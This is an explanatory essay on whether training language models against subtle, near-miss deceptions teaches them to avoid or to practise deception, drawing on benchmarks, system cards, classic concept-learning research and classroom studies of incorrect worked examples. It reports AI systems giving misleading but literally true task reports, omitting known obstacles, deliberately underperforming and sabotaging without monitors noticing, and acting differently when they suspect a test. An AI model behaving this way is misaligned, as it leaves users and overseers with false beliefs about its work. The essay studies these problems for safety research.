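# Does training against examples of subtle deception teach a model to avoid it or to do it?

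## What counts as learning to avoid deception and what counts as learning to deceive

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to predict text. Their developers then train them further on examples of answers they should give, and often on negative examples, which are answers they should not give. Developers use negative examples to discourage rudeness, dangerous instructions, bad code and dishonesty.

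A flat falsehood is easier to write and to catch than a near miss, which is a deceptive output that closely resembles an honest answer but would leave the reader with a false belief. The term comes from research on how learners pick up categories from examples, where it means a negative example that differs from a correct one in very few respects, ideally one. Developers have good reason to train against near misses, because these are the deceptions that people let through. The worry is that this training also shows the model a collection of well-made deceptions, so it might learn how to mislead people well instead of learning where honesty ends. The answer depends largely on how the training presents the deceptive text and on what people measure afterwards.

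### One test run, three reports

Suppose a coding agent, meaning a language model that edits and runs software for a user, changes some code and runs the project's 50 tests. It skips 2 because a file is missing, and the other 48 pass. An honest report would be "48 tests passed and I skipped 2 because a file was missing". A crude lie would be "all 50 tests passed". A subtly deceptive report would be "every test that ran passed", which is true but doesn't mention the skipped tests.

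The near miss, "every test that ran passed", is literally true, but most users who read it will still think that all the tests ran, and may release code that nobody has fully checked. It is also harder to catch than the crude lie, "all 50 tests passed". Anyone who opens the test log will see only 48 passes, which is enough to expose the crude lie but confirms the near miss.

Deceiving someone means causing them to believe something false. Honest mistakes can do that too, so the definition has to exclude them, usually by considering what information the model had. If the log had broken off early and the agent had wrongly concluded that all 50 tests passed, reporting "all 50 tests passed" would be a mistake rather than deception, even though it would mislead the user just as badly.

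In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure lying separately from inaccuracy. They define lying as stating something that differs from the model's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true, and inaccuracy as holding a false belief. A model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pushing it towards another one. For each of 1,500 test cases, they gave the model a pressure prompt, a task in which honesty gets in the way of some other aim. Separately, they asked about the same fact three times in a neutral way, and added two indirect questions if the fact was a yes-or-no matter. Another language model translated every answer into a position on one fixed proposition, and a program compared the positions. Hand labels on 150 examples agreed with the automatic pipeline 86.4% of the time, so the scores are somewhat noisy.

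The crude lie fails this test because the agent, if asked neutrally, would say that 2 tests did not run, which contradicts "all 50 tests passed." The near miss doesn't contradict anything the agent believes. It takes no position on whether all 50 tests passed, so under the scoring rules of Ren and colleagues it should count as evasion, not as a lie. They deliberately limited MASK to explicit falsehoods and left out deception by withholding information. That is sensible for a benchmark, since a judge cannot easily compare a missing sentence with a belief. But a model could get a perfect honesty score on MASK and still regularly write near misses.

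According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch post of November 2026, the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the accompanying safety document, describes the finding as a greater tendency to "omit known obstacles". These omissions count as deception rather than error because the models knew about the obstacles. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, so the models can report such obstacles but do so less often without the instructions.

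The previous generation had improved instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on that model's safety tests, describes coding tasks that OpenAI selected to tempt models into misleading final reports, including false claims of having finished or verified something. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, gave misleading reports four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test where the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI considers such behaviour serious partly because it interferes with people's ability to supervise the model. These comparisons show that a developer can make progress on misleading reports and lose some of it in the next release, but they don't show what caused either change.

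### Five ways to mark a text as bad

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these, or in logarithms a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Training on a text means adjusting the model so that some such number goes up or down. "Train the model against near misses" can therefore describe quite different procedures, and one of them makes the deceptive sentence more probable.

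A developer can attach a warning to a deceptive example, as in "the following report is misleading: every test that ran passed", and train the model on it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training that raises the probability of given example texts. This raises $p(y \mid x, w)$, the probability of the misleading report $y$ given the prompt $x$ and the warning $w$. The developer hopes that $p(y \mid x)$, the probability without the warning, stays the same, but nothing in the training objective ensures that it does.

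In a preference pair, the developer supplies two answers to the same prompt, an honest report and a subtly deceptive version of it, and marks the honest one as preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training on such pairs, widens the gap in log-probability between the two answers. This is intended to make the deceptive words less likely, but DPO optimizes only the gap, which can widen in several ways, including some in which the honest answer also becomes less likely.

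Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own outputs. The agent finishes its task and writes a report, a grader scores the report, and training makes low-scoring outputs less likely. If the agent writes "every test that ran passed" and the grader notices the 2 missing tests, that wording becomes less likely. If the grader misses the omission and scores the report well, the wording becomes more likely. This is called on-policy training because the model generates the outputs during training. Off-policy training uses outputs from a fixed dataset, as SFT on warned examples normally does and preference training often does. The difference matters for deception because an off-policy dataset can contain tricks the model would never have come up with, while on-policy training penalizes only things the model already does.

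Developers often add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, which penalizes the model for drifting away from the output distribution of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. The penalty measures how much more probable the trained model makes its own outputs than the reference model does, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over those outputs. This discourages abrupt changes of style. Because the penalty depends on distance from the reference model and not on honesty, it discourages the model from adopting a deception that the reference model would almost never have written, but also from dropping a habit of deception that the reference model already had.

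Training can also lower the probability of a text directly, without a preferred answer beside it. Some methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model, work this way. They make the deceptive words less likely by construction, but they don't determine what becomes more likely instead. This makes near misses awkward to train against, because an honest agent could have written "every test that ran passed, but 2 did not run". That sentence begins with the near miss, which is deceptive because it stops before mentioning the 2 tests that did not run. A method that penalises every token of the near miss therefore also penalises most of the honest report.

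Finally, the developer can give the model the near miss to read and train it to answer "honest" or "deceptive". The result is a kind of lie detector, a classifier that predicts from a model's text or internal activations whether an output is deceptive. This training raises the probability of the correct label. If the developer computes the training signal only on the label, it doesn't directly change the probability of the deceptive words, but it may do so indirectly because the same network produces both the labels and the model's other text.

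Suppose a model would write a particular clever near miss once in a million reports. Users wouldn't notice if training lowered that rate to one in a billion, but raising it to one in a hundred would matter a lot. Suppressing such rare behaviour therefore has little direct benefit, though the negative examples may teach the model something about neighbouring cases, and they could do real harm if the model learns to imitate them.

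### Recognising lies, telling fewer and telling better ones

Any of these procedures may change the model in several ways at once. The model may get better at recognising deception. It may learn avoidance, which means producing deceptive outputs less often in situations where it could deceive. It may also gain technique, which is the ability to deceive successfully, whether or not it tends to do so.

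Two measures help separate avoidance from technique. Lie frequency is the share of opportunities in which the model makes a deceptive claim. Lie success is the share of deceptive claims that go undetected and achieve their purpose. In the testing example, every finished run with a skipped test is an opportunity, and a near miss succeeds if the user accepts the code without finding out about the 2 skipped tests. Both terms use "lie" slightly loosely, to cover near misses as well as outright falsehoods.

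Of these, the ability to recognize deception is the weakest evidence of how a model will behave. Ren and colleagues found that models acknowledged in self-reports that they had lied. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but score lower on honesty (−0.60). The ten models in the headline comparison lied in 26.6% to 63.0% of cases. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems, but the results still show that a model can make a statement it knows is a lie.

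The three changes can also happen together. The figures below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses the model labels correctly | 60% | 90% |
| Lie frequency | 40% | 20% |
| Lie success | 25% | 60% |
| Successful deceptions per 100 opportunities | 10 | 12 |

The model in the table recognises deception better and deceives half as often, but its users end up with more false beliefs than before. Someone who measured only how often it deceives would report a large improvement. The rate of successful deception per opportunity is how often the model lies times the share of lies that succeed, so halving the frequency helps only if that share less than doubles.

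Measuring only the share of lies that succeed could mislead in the other direction. Suppose the 40 lies before training consisted of 30 crude ones, of which 3 succeeded, and 10 near misses, of which 7 did. If training removes every crude lie and leaves the near misses unchanged, the success rate rises from 25% to 70% because the crude lies no longer lower the average. The model has learned no new trick, and successful deceptions have fallen from 10 to 7. A better test of whether the model has become more skilled at deception is to instruct it to deceive as well as it can, before and after training, and compare the results.

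OpenAI ran roughly this kind of test on GPT-6 Astra, and the results look much like the mixed case, with a lower inclination to mislead but considerable ability to do so. On ordinary tests, Astra misreported its work less than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the company's internal monitors noticing. Because Astra is a different and more capable model, rather than Sol with further training on negative examples, the comparison doesn't show whether honesty training added to its skill at deception.

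Lie frequency is hard to measure because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In a simulation built from 54,218 past coding tasks, OpenAI found signs in the models' written reasoning that they suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI excluded the tasks with such signs, flags for serious misbehaviour of all kinds still fell by about 57%. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can suspect a test without writing the suspicion down.

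Training on near misses could teach a model both to avoid deception and how to deceive, and people disagree about which effect to expect. The optimistic case is that the model hardly needs a special dataset to learn that a true sentence can mislead, because its general training included advertising copy, small print and political statements. It lacks a strong tendency not to write such sentences. Crude lies are poor material for building that tendency, because a model can avoid them by following a simple rule such as "never state a wrong number". That rule still allows "every test that ran passed" when 2 tests were skipped. If the training pairs this near miss with an honest report, the rule can't separate them. The main difference is that the honest report mentions the skipped tests, so the training has to act on that. With luck, the model also learns to mention a search that returned nothing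 or a document that would not open.

Sceptics can accept that a model learns from advertising copy and small print that true sentences can mislead, and still worry that these examples will teach it to deceive. The model may not yet know how to write such a sentence at the end of a coding task, for a user who has the test log open, and each near miss in the dataset shows it how. The model may also learn a much narrower lesson than the developer intended. If it learns to avoid "every test that ran passed", it can still write "no tests failed", which is just as true and just as misleading, and which may appear nowhere in the dataset. Learning more precisely where honesty ends also helps the model predict which misleading statements will get past a reader or a lie detector. The worry is strongest for SFT on warned examples, where training makes the deceptive words more probable. It is weaker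 for on-policy penalties, because the only deception the model sees there is its own, but a grader that passes "no tests failed" will reward the model for finding that wording.

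## Near misses in concept learning, from toy blocks to language models

Researchers were teaching machines with near misses decades before deceptive chatbots became a concern. Winston's (1970) MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, presented a program that learns to recognise simple structures made of toy blocks. Winston published a version of the work as a book chapter in 1975. The program stores what it has learned in a form people can read, so they can see exactly what each example adds, which is rarely possible with a language model.

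### An arch and two near misses

The program represents a scene as a network. Each block is a node, and labelled links record relations such as "supports" and "touches". In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) describe a lesson in which a teacher shows the program four scenes and says which are arches.

The lesson starts with an arch, two upright blocks with a third lying across them. The program stores the network for this scene under the name "arch", but it can't yet determine which parts of the network matter. The gap between the uprights might be essential or just an accident of how somebody placed the blocks.

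Next the teacher pushes the uprights together, leaving no gap. The program compares the new network with everything in its memory, including tables and towers, and finds that the arch is the closest match. It tentatively calls the scene an arch, and the teacher says it isn't one. The comparison has already shown that the uprights now touch, so the program marks the contact relation in its description of an arch with a "rejection pointer", which means that a structure whose uprights touch can't be an arch.

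In the third scene the top block no longer rests on the uprights, and the teacher again says that this is not an arch. The main difference this time is that the "supports" relation is missing, so the program adds an "enforcement pointer" to it, which means that the uprights of an arch must support the top block.

The last scene is an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, so the program has to loosen its description. It looks for the smallest class it knows that contains both bricks and wedges, finds "prism", and allows any prism on top. If the teacher had used a pyramid, the smallest suitable class would have been "object", and any block would have qualified. The finished definition is a prism resting on two upright blocks that don't touch each other.

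Both strict conditions in that definition come from near misses. A teacher could have shown the program a hundred arches with a gap between the uprights, and all of them would have been consistent with the gap being optional.

### Which difference to blame

Suppose the teacher had pushed the uprights together and put a wedge on top in the same scene, then said "not an arch". The program might have concluded that arches can't have wedges on top, which is false. Porter (1983), in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning*, explains why this problem arises only with negative examples. If a genuine arch differs from the current description in five ways, all five differences must be acceptable. If a non-arch differs in five ways, at least one of them is disqualifying, but the label doesn't reveal which. With $n$ differences, the blame could fall on any non-empty set of them, which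 gives

$$2^n - 1$$

possible explanations. Five differences leave 31 and a single difference leaves one. Winston therefore allowed only near misses as negative examples.

Other programs can learn from negative examples that differ from the concept in many ways, but they need more examples to do it. LEX, which Porter also covers, learns to solve integration problems. Given a negative example, it keeps every minimal way of tightening its definition, then discards the bad ones as further examples arrive.

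A learner can interpret even a single difference in more than one way. *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (Bundy, 1981) describes a reconstruction of Winston's program that keeps two definitions at once, the strictest and the loosest that fit the evidence so far. Arches loosen the strict definition, near misses tighten the loose one, and the program has learned the concept when the two match. The program relies on small, handwritten trees of relations. In one tree, two blocks are either separate or touching, and touching blocks either "marry" or "abut". If the teacher shows uprights that abut and says "not an arch", the program also rules out uprights that marry, because the tree has no category that includes "separate" and "marry" but leaves out "abut". The program generalises correctly from this one example only because the person who wrote the tree grouped the two kinds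 of contact together.

The coding agent that skipped 2 of its 50 tests could report honestly that "every test that ran passed, but 2 did not run", or misleadingly that "every test that ran passed". A person sees only that the misleading report leaves out the skipped tests, but the honest report is also longer and contains a numeral and the word "but". A model that attributes the label to length will learn to write longer reports. Winston's program can't make this kind of mistake because its designer decided in advance which properties it could use. A language model can use a vast number of properties, so two texts that look minimally different to the developer may differ in many that the model can use. The obvious remedy is to vary the pairs, so that some honest reports are short and some misleading ones are full of numbers.

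Winston's program also needs a lot of help. A teacher has to choose the examples and put them in a sensible order, and Minsky and Papert warn that a bad order can send the program irreparably off track. Somebody has to specify which differences matter most, so that support and contact count for more than colour. The labels also have to be right. According to Bundy's documentation, if the program classifies the evidence as contradictory, it will try to revise an earlier choice and then "collapse in a heap".

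Examples of deception are harder to label correctly than examples of arches. "Every test that ran passed" is misleading if some tests were skipped and honest if none were. If a developer labels the sentence without showing the model the test log, the model will see contradictory labels for the same sentence. This won't make a neural network's training fail outright, but the network may well learn to avoid the phrase altogether or to ignore the label.

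Winston's program learns to recognise arches but doesn't build any. Minsky and Papert point out that it would not be hard to turn the finished description into a procedure for building them. By the same reasoning, it would not be hard to build a convincing fake by following every condition in the description except one. An accurate account of where a category ends is equally useful to someone who wants to stay inside it and someone who wants to stop just outside. Winston's program poses no such risk because its description sits in a separate data structure that isn't connected to a robot hand, whereas a language model has no such separation.

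### Near misses without a teacher

Winston's teacher has to know how the program describes arches to pick an example that differs from an arch in one respect. In *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015) list this among the program's main limits, along with the fact that it keeps only one description per concept and that Winston tried it only on blocks. Their system, ALIGN, finds near misses by itself.

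ALIGN still needs labelled examples, but nobody has to pair them up. Given a new sketch of an arch, it searches its memory for similar sketches with a different label, such as a bridge. If the similarity is above a set threshold, it treats the two as a near miss and lines up their parts. A relation that holds only in the arch becomes a provisional requirement for arches, and a relation that holds only in the bridge becomes a provisional reason to reject something as an arch. Many of these provisional rules are wrong because two sketches always differ in irrelevant ways, so ALIGN checks them against other arches it has grouped with the new one. It drops any requirement that one of those arches fails to meet and any reason for rejection that would exclude one of them.

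McLure and colleagues compared ALIGN with a version that lacked the near-miss step. On 44 sketches of things like arches, bridges and triangles, the version without near misses got 55% right, and ALIGN improved on that by 7%. On 60 regions of a game map, where the system had to tell bays from peninsulas and straits from isthmuses, near misses raised the best accuracy from 62% to 77%. The datasets are tiny, but the two versions differed only in their use of near misses, so the gain is hard to attribute to anything else.

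The benefit was greatest at an intermediate similarity threshold, which McLure and colleagues call a "sweet spot". With a low threshold, ALIGN compared examples that had little in common and produced many guesses about incidental differences. With a very high one, it formed such small groups of examples that it had little to check its guesses against. A developer with a large archive of labelled agent reports could similarly search it for pairs of nearly identical runs in which one report is honest and the other misleading. People would still have to make sure the labels were correct.

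### A copy of the model trained on wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, applied Winston's idea to language models. They wanted to measure the effect of wrong answers separately from the effect of right ones, which is difficult when a single model trains on both. They therefore used SFT to train two copies of the same base model, one on questions with correct answers and the other on questions with incorrect answers. Each copy consists of the fixed base model and an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts.

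Nothing in the training tells the second copy that its answers are wrong. It simply learns to make them more probable, as the first copy does with correct answers. The wrong answers become negative examples only when Hamdan and Yuret combine the two. For a question $q$ and a candidate answer $a$, the combined score is

$$s(q, a) = \log p^{+}(a \mid q) - \log p^{-}(a \mid q)$$

where $p^{+}$ is the probability according to the copy trained on right answers and $p^{-}$ the probability according to the copy trained on wrong ones. The system, which they call Likra, picks the candidate with the highest score.

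Their main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. One question is which of sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water is a compound. The answer is table salt. Salt water is a mixture, but it makes a good near miss because it contains a compound and sounds like one. The figures below are invented to show how the subtraction works.

| Log-likelihood | Table salt | Salt water |
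|---|---|---|
| Right-answer copy | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Wrong-answer copy | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Difference | 1.0 | −0.8 |

The right-answer copy scores salt water slightly higher than table salt, so it would get the question wrong on its own. The wrong-answer copy scores salt water higher by a much wider margin, so subtracting its scores from the right-answer copy's puts table salt ahead.

Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, scored 60% on ARC-Challenge before training. Training on all 6,615 available questions with their correct answers raised the score to 66%. Adding the wrong-answer copy raised it to 81%. Hamdan and Yuret repeated the experiment with two other models and with HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text.

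| Model and test | Before training | Right answers only | With wrong-answer copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

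Mistral-7B improved suddenly on ARC-Challenge, gaining nearly 15 percentage points when the number of wrong examples rose from 64 to 128, which took only eight more updates to the weights. Doubling the number of right examples added less than one point on average. The right answers were almost unnecessary. When Hamdan and Yuret subtracted the wrong-answer copy from the untrained base model instead, the learning curve looked much the same.

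They also varied how plausible the wrong answers were. In one training set, each wrong answer was another option for the same question, such as "salt water". A second set used wrong answers to other science questions, pairing the question about compounds with "reduce the energy requirements". A third used text from a different test, such as "is playing the piano". More plausible wrong answers helped more, as Winston's work would suggest. But even the unrelated ones raised accuracy to about 70%, compared with 66% from training on right answers alone. That doesn't follow from Winston's argument, since "is playing the piano" differs from "table salt" in nearly every respect.

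### Where the improvement comes from

Hamdan and Yuret measured how training each copy changed the probability of various answers to test questions that neither copy had seen. The right-answer copy became more likely to give correct answers, but hardly less likely to give plausible wrong ones. The wrong-answer copy became considerably more likely to give plausible wrong answers and less likely to give correct ones, although it had never seen a correct answer during this training.

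The wrong-answer copy, which was trained on near misses, became more likely to produce them, including on new questions. Used by itself as a chatbot, it would be a worse source of scientific information than the original model. Accuracy improved only because Hamdan and Yuret subtracted the copy's output, and this subtraction becomes more useful as the copy gets better at preferring plausible errors. In the invented example, the copy gives salt water a log-likelihood 2.0 higher than table salt, which makes it about seven times as likely to write the wrong answer as the right one. Subtracting that difference lets the combined system choose correctly.

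Recognition and production therefore improved together, and the arrangement is safe only because the two abilities are stored in separate weights. Anyone can remove the wrong-answer adapter and recover the original model. Most learners can't separate the two this way. A pupil who studies a worked error in a mathematics class stores it in the same brain as the correct method, and DPO trains one set of weights on both the good and the bad answer.

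Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't contain much information about the test questions, so the base model must already have had the knowledge to answer them, and the wrong examples only made it accessible. This supports the optimistic view of training against near misses, on which a model has already learned roughly where honesty ends and needs a little more training to act on it. But the argument applies equally to the wrong-answer copy considered on its own. Its tendency to favour plausible errors over correct answers on unfamiliar questions can't have come from a few hundred examples either, so the base model must already have had most of what it needed for that too, and a small amount of training brought it out.

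### What the wrong options give away

All of this rests on multiple-choice tests, and there are reasons to distrust them. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct answer from the options without seeing the question. It reached 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset that other researchers had cleaned up to remove such flaws. Wrong options evidently have a recognisable style, which is unsurprising for HellaSwag because an older language model wrote the wrong endings.

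Subtracting a wrong-answer copy that had learned only this style would still improve the score, which could account for much of the jump to 96% on HellaSwag. The ARC-Challenge result is harder to explain this way. The wrong answers that Hamdan and Yuret borrowed from other ARC questions came from the same pool as the plausible ones, so they had the same style, but they helped less. The extra benefit of the plausible answers must depend somehow on how they relate to the question.

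Style may also be part of the reason why unrelated answers help. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that a language model's preference for an answer depends partly on how common the wording is. Asked what someone should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give "whirlpool bath" a low probability merely because people usually write "bathtub". They corrected for this by dividing the probability of an answer given the question by its probability without the question, which in logarithms is again a subtraction:

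$$\log p(a \mid q) - \log p(a \mid \text{no question})$$

With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 43.2% to 45.5%, compared with the usual method of averaging log-likelihoods over the length of the answer. A copy of Mistral-7B that has learned to answer science questions with random phrases may have learned mainly to ignore the question. Subtracting that copy would then make roughly the same correction, and the gain from 66% to 70% is in the same range. The correction can't explain the other gains, because it is far too small to bring ARC-Challenge to 81%, and on HellaSwag it lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 77.2% to 53.5%.

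A more recent experiment shows that this can go badly wrong when a language model writes the near misses, which is how many developers would get subtle deceptions in bulk. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval models, which search a collection for the document that best matches a query. They used a benchmark in which the model has to find a reworded version of a mathematics problem among near misses, which are small edits that turn it into a different problem. A language model wrote both the reworded problems and the near misses.

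Habibullah and colleagues trained two copies of a small retrieval model on 6,145 examples each. Another company's language model wrote the first copy's examples, following the benchmark's published instructions, and algebra software generated and checked the second copy's. On the benchmark's easiest level, the first copy found the right document 62% of the time and the second 17%. The researchers then tested both copies on competition problems that different countries had printed in different languages, with no language model involved. The first copy's lead shrank from 45 points to about 10, and both copies did worse than the model had before training.

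The hardest level of the benchmark is the closest to Winston's set-up. The correct match is a heavily reworded problem, and the near misses are slight edits of the query. Models trained only on rewordings scored zero on this level, and adding near misses to the training raised their scores. But the models that scored highest on this level were worse at spotting near misses that no language model had written than models trained on both ordinary rewordings and the algebra-checked near misses. The highest-scoring models had partly learned how a language model makes a near miss.

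The same thing could easily happen with deception. If a language model writes all the misleading reports in a training set, they will probably mislead in certain recurring ways, and the trained model may learn to avoid those and little else. It would still score very well on a test set from the same source. A fairer test would use misleading reports from elsewhere, such as those people have found in records of real agent runs.

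### From choosing answers to writing them

Likra can rank answers it is given, but Hamdan and Yuret concede that it is hard to generate text with it. Its score is the difference between the two copies' log-likelihoods, so a string that is nearly impossible under both copies can still get a high score. Gibberish with a log-likelihood of −60 under one copy and −70 under the other would score 10 and beat table salt, which scored 1 in the invented example. Multiple-choice tests don't offer gibberish as an option, but a model that writes freely has to choose among all possible strings, most of which are gibberish.

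There is a way round this, which predates Likra. *DExperts* (2021) combines three models while the text is being written: a general language model, an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text such as insults. For each token the system computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\right)$$

where $z_t$, $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the raw scores that the three models give to every possible next token, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and softmax converts the result into probabilities. Because the general model keeps its full weight, gibberish stays improbable.

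In theory, this method suits near-miss deception rather well. If an expert were trained on honest test reports and an anti-expert on misleading ones, both would give similar scores to each word of "every test that ran passed", so their scores would roughly cancel and leave those words alone. The scores would differ after "passed", where the anti-expert would rate a full stop higher than the expert would, and the expert would give more weight to a comma and "but 2 did not run". The subtraction would therefore act exactly where the misleading report ends.

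The drawback is that the developer must keep a model that specialises in misleading reports and run it whenever the system writes something. The developer could also use such a model only as a judge. Hamdan and Yuret suggest that Likra could check answers for accuracy or detect hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. A similar model trained on near-miss deceptions would be a kind of lie detector, and the model that talks to users would never have to train on the deceptions. The specialist would still exist, though, and anyone who obtained its weights could use it to write deceptions.

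Hamdan and Yuret's experiment contains no deception, so it is uncertain how far any of this carries over. "Salt water" is a factual error that no user relies on, and nobody checked whether the model believed something else when it gave that answer. The wrong-answer copy did lower the probability of correct answers it had never seen, which suggests that it was using some knowledge of the truth to avoid it. That would be closer to lying than to ignorance. But the copy could also have been responding in part to the style of the wrong options. Telling these explanations apart would require asking it about the same facts in a neutral way, as Ren and colleagues do in MASK, to see whether it still knows that table salt is the compound.

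## Incorrect worked examples in mathematics classes

Many mathematics teachers have long had a worry similar to the developer's, that showing learners an error may teach them to make it. Barbieri and Silla (2023), in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, describe teachers who hesitate to display errors in case pupils adopt them. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* gives the psychologist B. F. Skinner as a famous example of a scholar who took a negative view of errors. In the 1950s Skinner designed teaching machines that advanced in steps so small that pupils would rarely answer wrongly.

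Researchers have used incorrect worked examples to test whether studying mistakes teaches pupils to avoid them or to make them. A worked example is a problem with its solution written out step by step. An incorrect one contains a mistake, usually a common one, attributed to a fictional pupil.

### Finding, explaining and fixing an error

Suppose the fictional pupil says that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. The pupil is reading the digits after the point as a whole number. Correct examples alone may not get rid of this rule, because it often gives the right answer, as it does when comparing 0.75 with 0.2 or 0.48 with 0.31. A class could work through dozens of comparisons like these and become more confident in the rule.

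The lesson asks the real pupils to find, explain and fix the mistake. They point to the step that compares 25 with 7, then explain that the 7 stands for seven tenths, whereas 0.25 is only two tenths and five hundredths. To fix the mistake, they might write the numbers as 0.25 and 0.70 and conclude that 0.7 is larger. A pupil who only reads that the answer is wrong can skip all this, and may wrongly decide that the shorter decimal is always larger.

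Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014), in *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, tried this with 208 middle-school pupils. Half the design was the treatment just described, and the comparison group solved equivalent problems and received feedback. The groups did about equally well straight afterwards, but on a later test the pupils who had worked on errors did better, and they were also more accurate at judging which of their own answers were right. McLaren, Adams and Mayer repeated the study in 2015 with 390 pupils and found the same pattern, with no difference at once and an advantage of $d = 0.33$ a week later. Here

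$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores of the two groups and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.33 puts the average pupil in the error group ahead of about 63% of the comparison group. That is a modest gain, but the comparison was a demanding one, since the other pupils also had feedback and also explained correct solutions.

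It isn't clear why the advantage takes a week to appear, but struggle may be part of the reason. In *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019) inferred pupils' feelings from the tutor's step-by-step logs. They linked incorrect examples to better learning, and also to more confusion and frustration. But the more confused and frustrated pupils tended to learn less, so the confusion itself probably wasn't what helped.

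### Prior knowledge, explanation and feedback

Outside the decimal tutor, the results are less consistent. Durkin (2009), in *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, found that 74 pupils aged about 9 to 11 learned more about decimals by comparing an incorrect solution with a correct one than by comparing two correct ones. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson published what appears to be the same experiment in 2012. Durkin's 2012 dissertation, *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, describes a trial with 342 pupils in which incorrect examples made no overall difference. In algebra, the second of two classroom experiments by Booth and colleagues (2013) suggested that incorrect examples, alone or mixed with correct ones, especially helped conceptual understanding.

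The results may be inconsistent because pupils differ in what they already know. Große and Renkl (2007) asked university students to explain correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. Students who knew the topic well learned more from the incorrect solutions, but those who didn't learned from them only when the errors were highlighted. Someone who doesn't know the right method can't easily tell which step is wrong, a difficulty that Winston's single-difference rule was meant to remove.

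Heemsoth and Heinze (2014), in *The impact of incorrect examples on learning fractions*, found something similar over 11 lessons with sixth-grade pupils. The group that studied incorrect examples developed a better understanding of wrong strategies, which educational researchers call "negative knowledge". Only the stronger pupils in that group became better at fractions as a result. The weaker ones would have done better with correct examples, so understanding wrong strategies didn't by itself improve their work with fractions.

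In algebra classes, by contrast, Barbieri and Booth (2016) found that incorrect examples particularly helped pupils with little prior knowledge. In the two decimal studies, prior knowledge made no significant difference. Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues (2020) note in *Refuting Misconceptions* that nearly all the studies in which prior knowledge did matter used pencil and paper. A computer tutor checks answers as the pupil works, which may be enough to keep weaker pupils from getting confused.

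They built such a tutor themselves and used it to teach fractions to 75 undergraduates. Both versions gave hints and feedback, and one also showed incorrect solutions. Both groups improved, but the incorrect solutions made no significant difference. Among students who started with low scores, the group that saw errors gained 5.6 points out of 18 and the other group gained 3.5. Among those who started with high scores, the group that saw errors gained 1.0 and the other group gained 2.0. This pattern could easily be due to chance because each subgroup had so few students, but the statistical evidence that incorrect solutions had no effect was also weak.

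*Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* (Barbieri and Devlin, 2024) compared three treatments for pupils who had just got a sample fraction problem wrong. Some pupils studied only correct or only incorrect examples, some studied a mixture, and some solved problems with corrective feedback. The mixture worked better than either kind of example alone, both for fraction knowledge and for reducing errors that pupils made with high confidence, but no better than solving problems with feedback. The abstract gives a total of 130 pupils but group sizes that add up to 140, which doesn't affect this conclusion.

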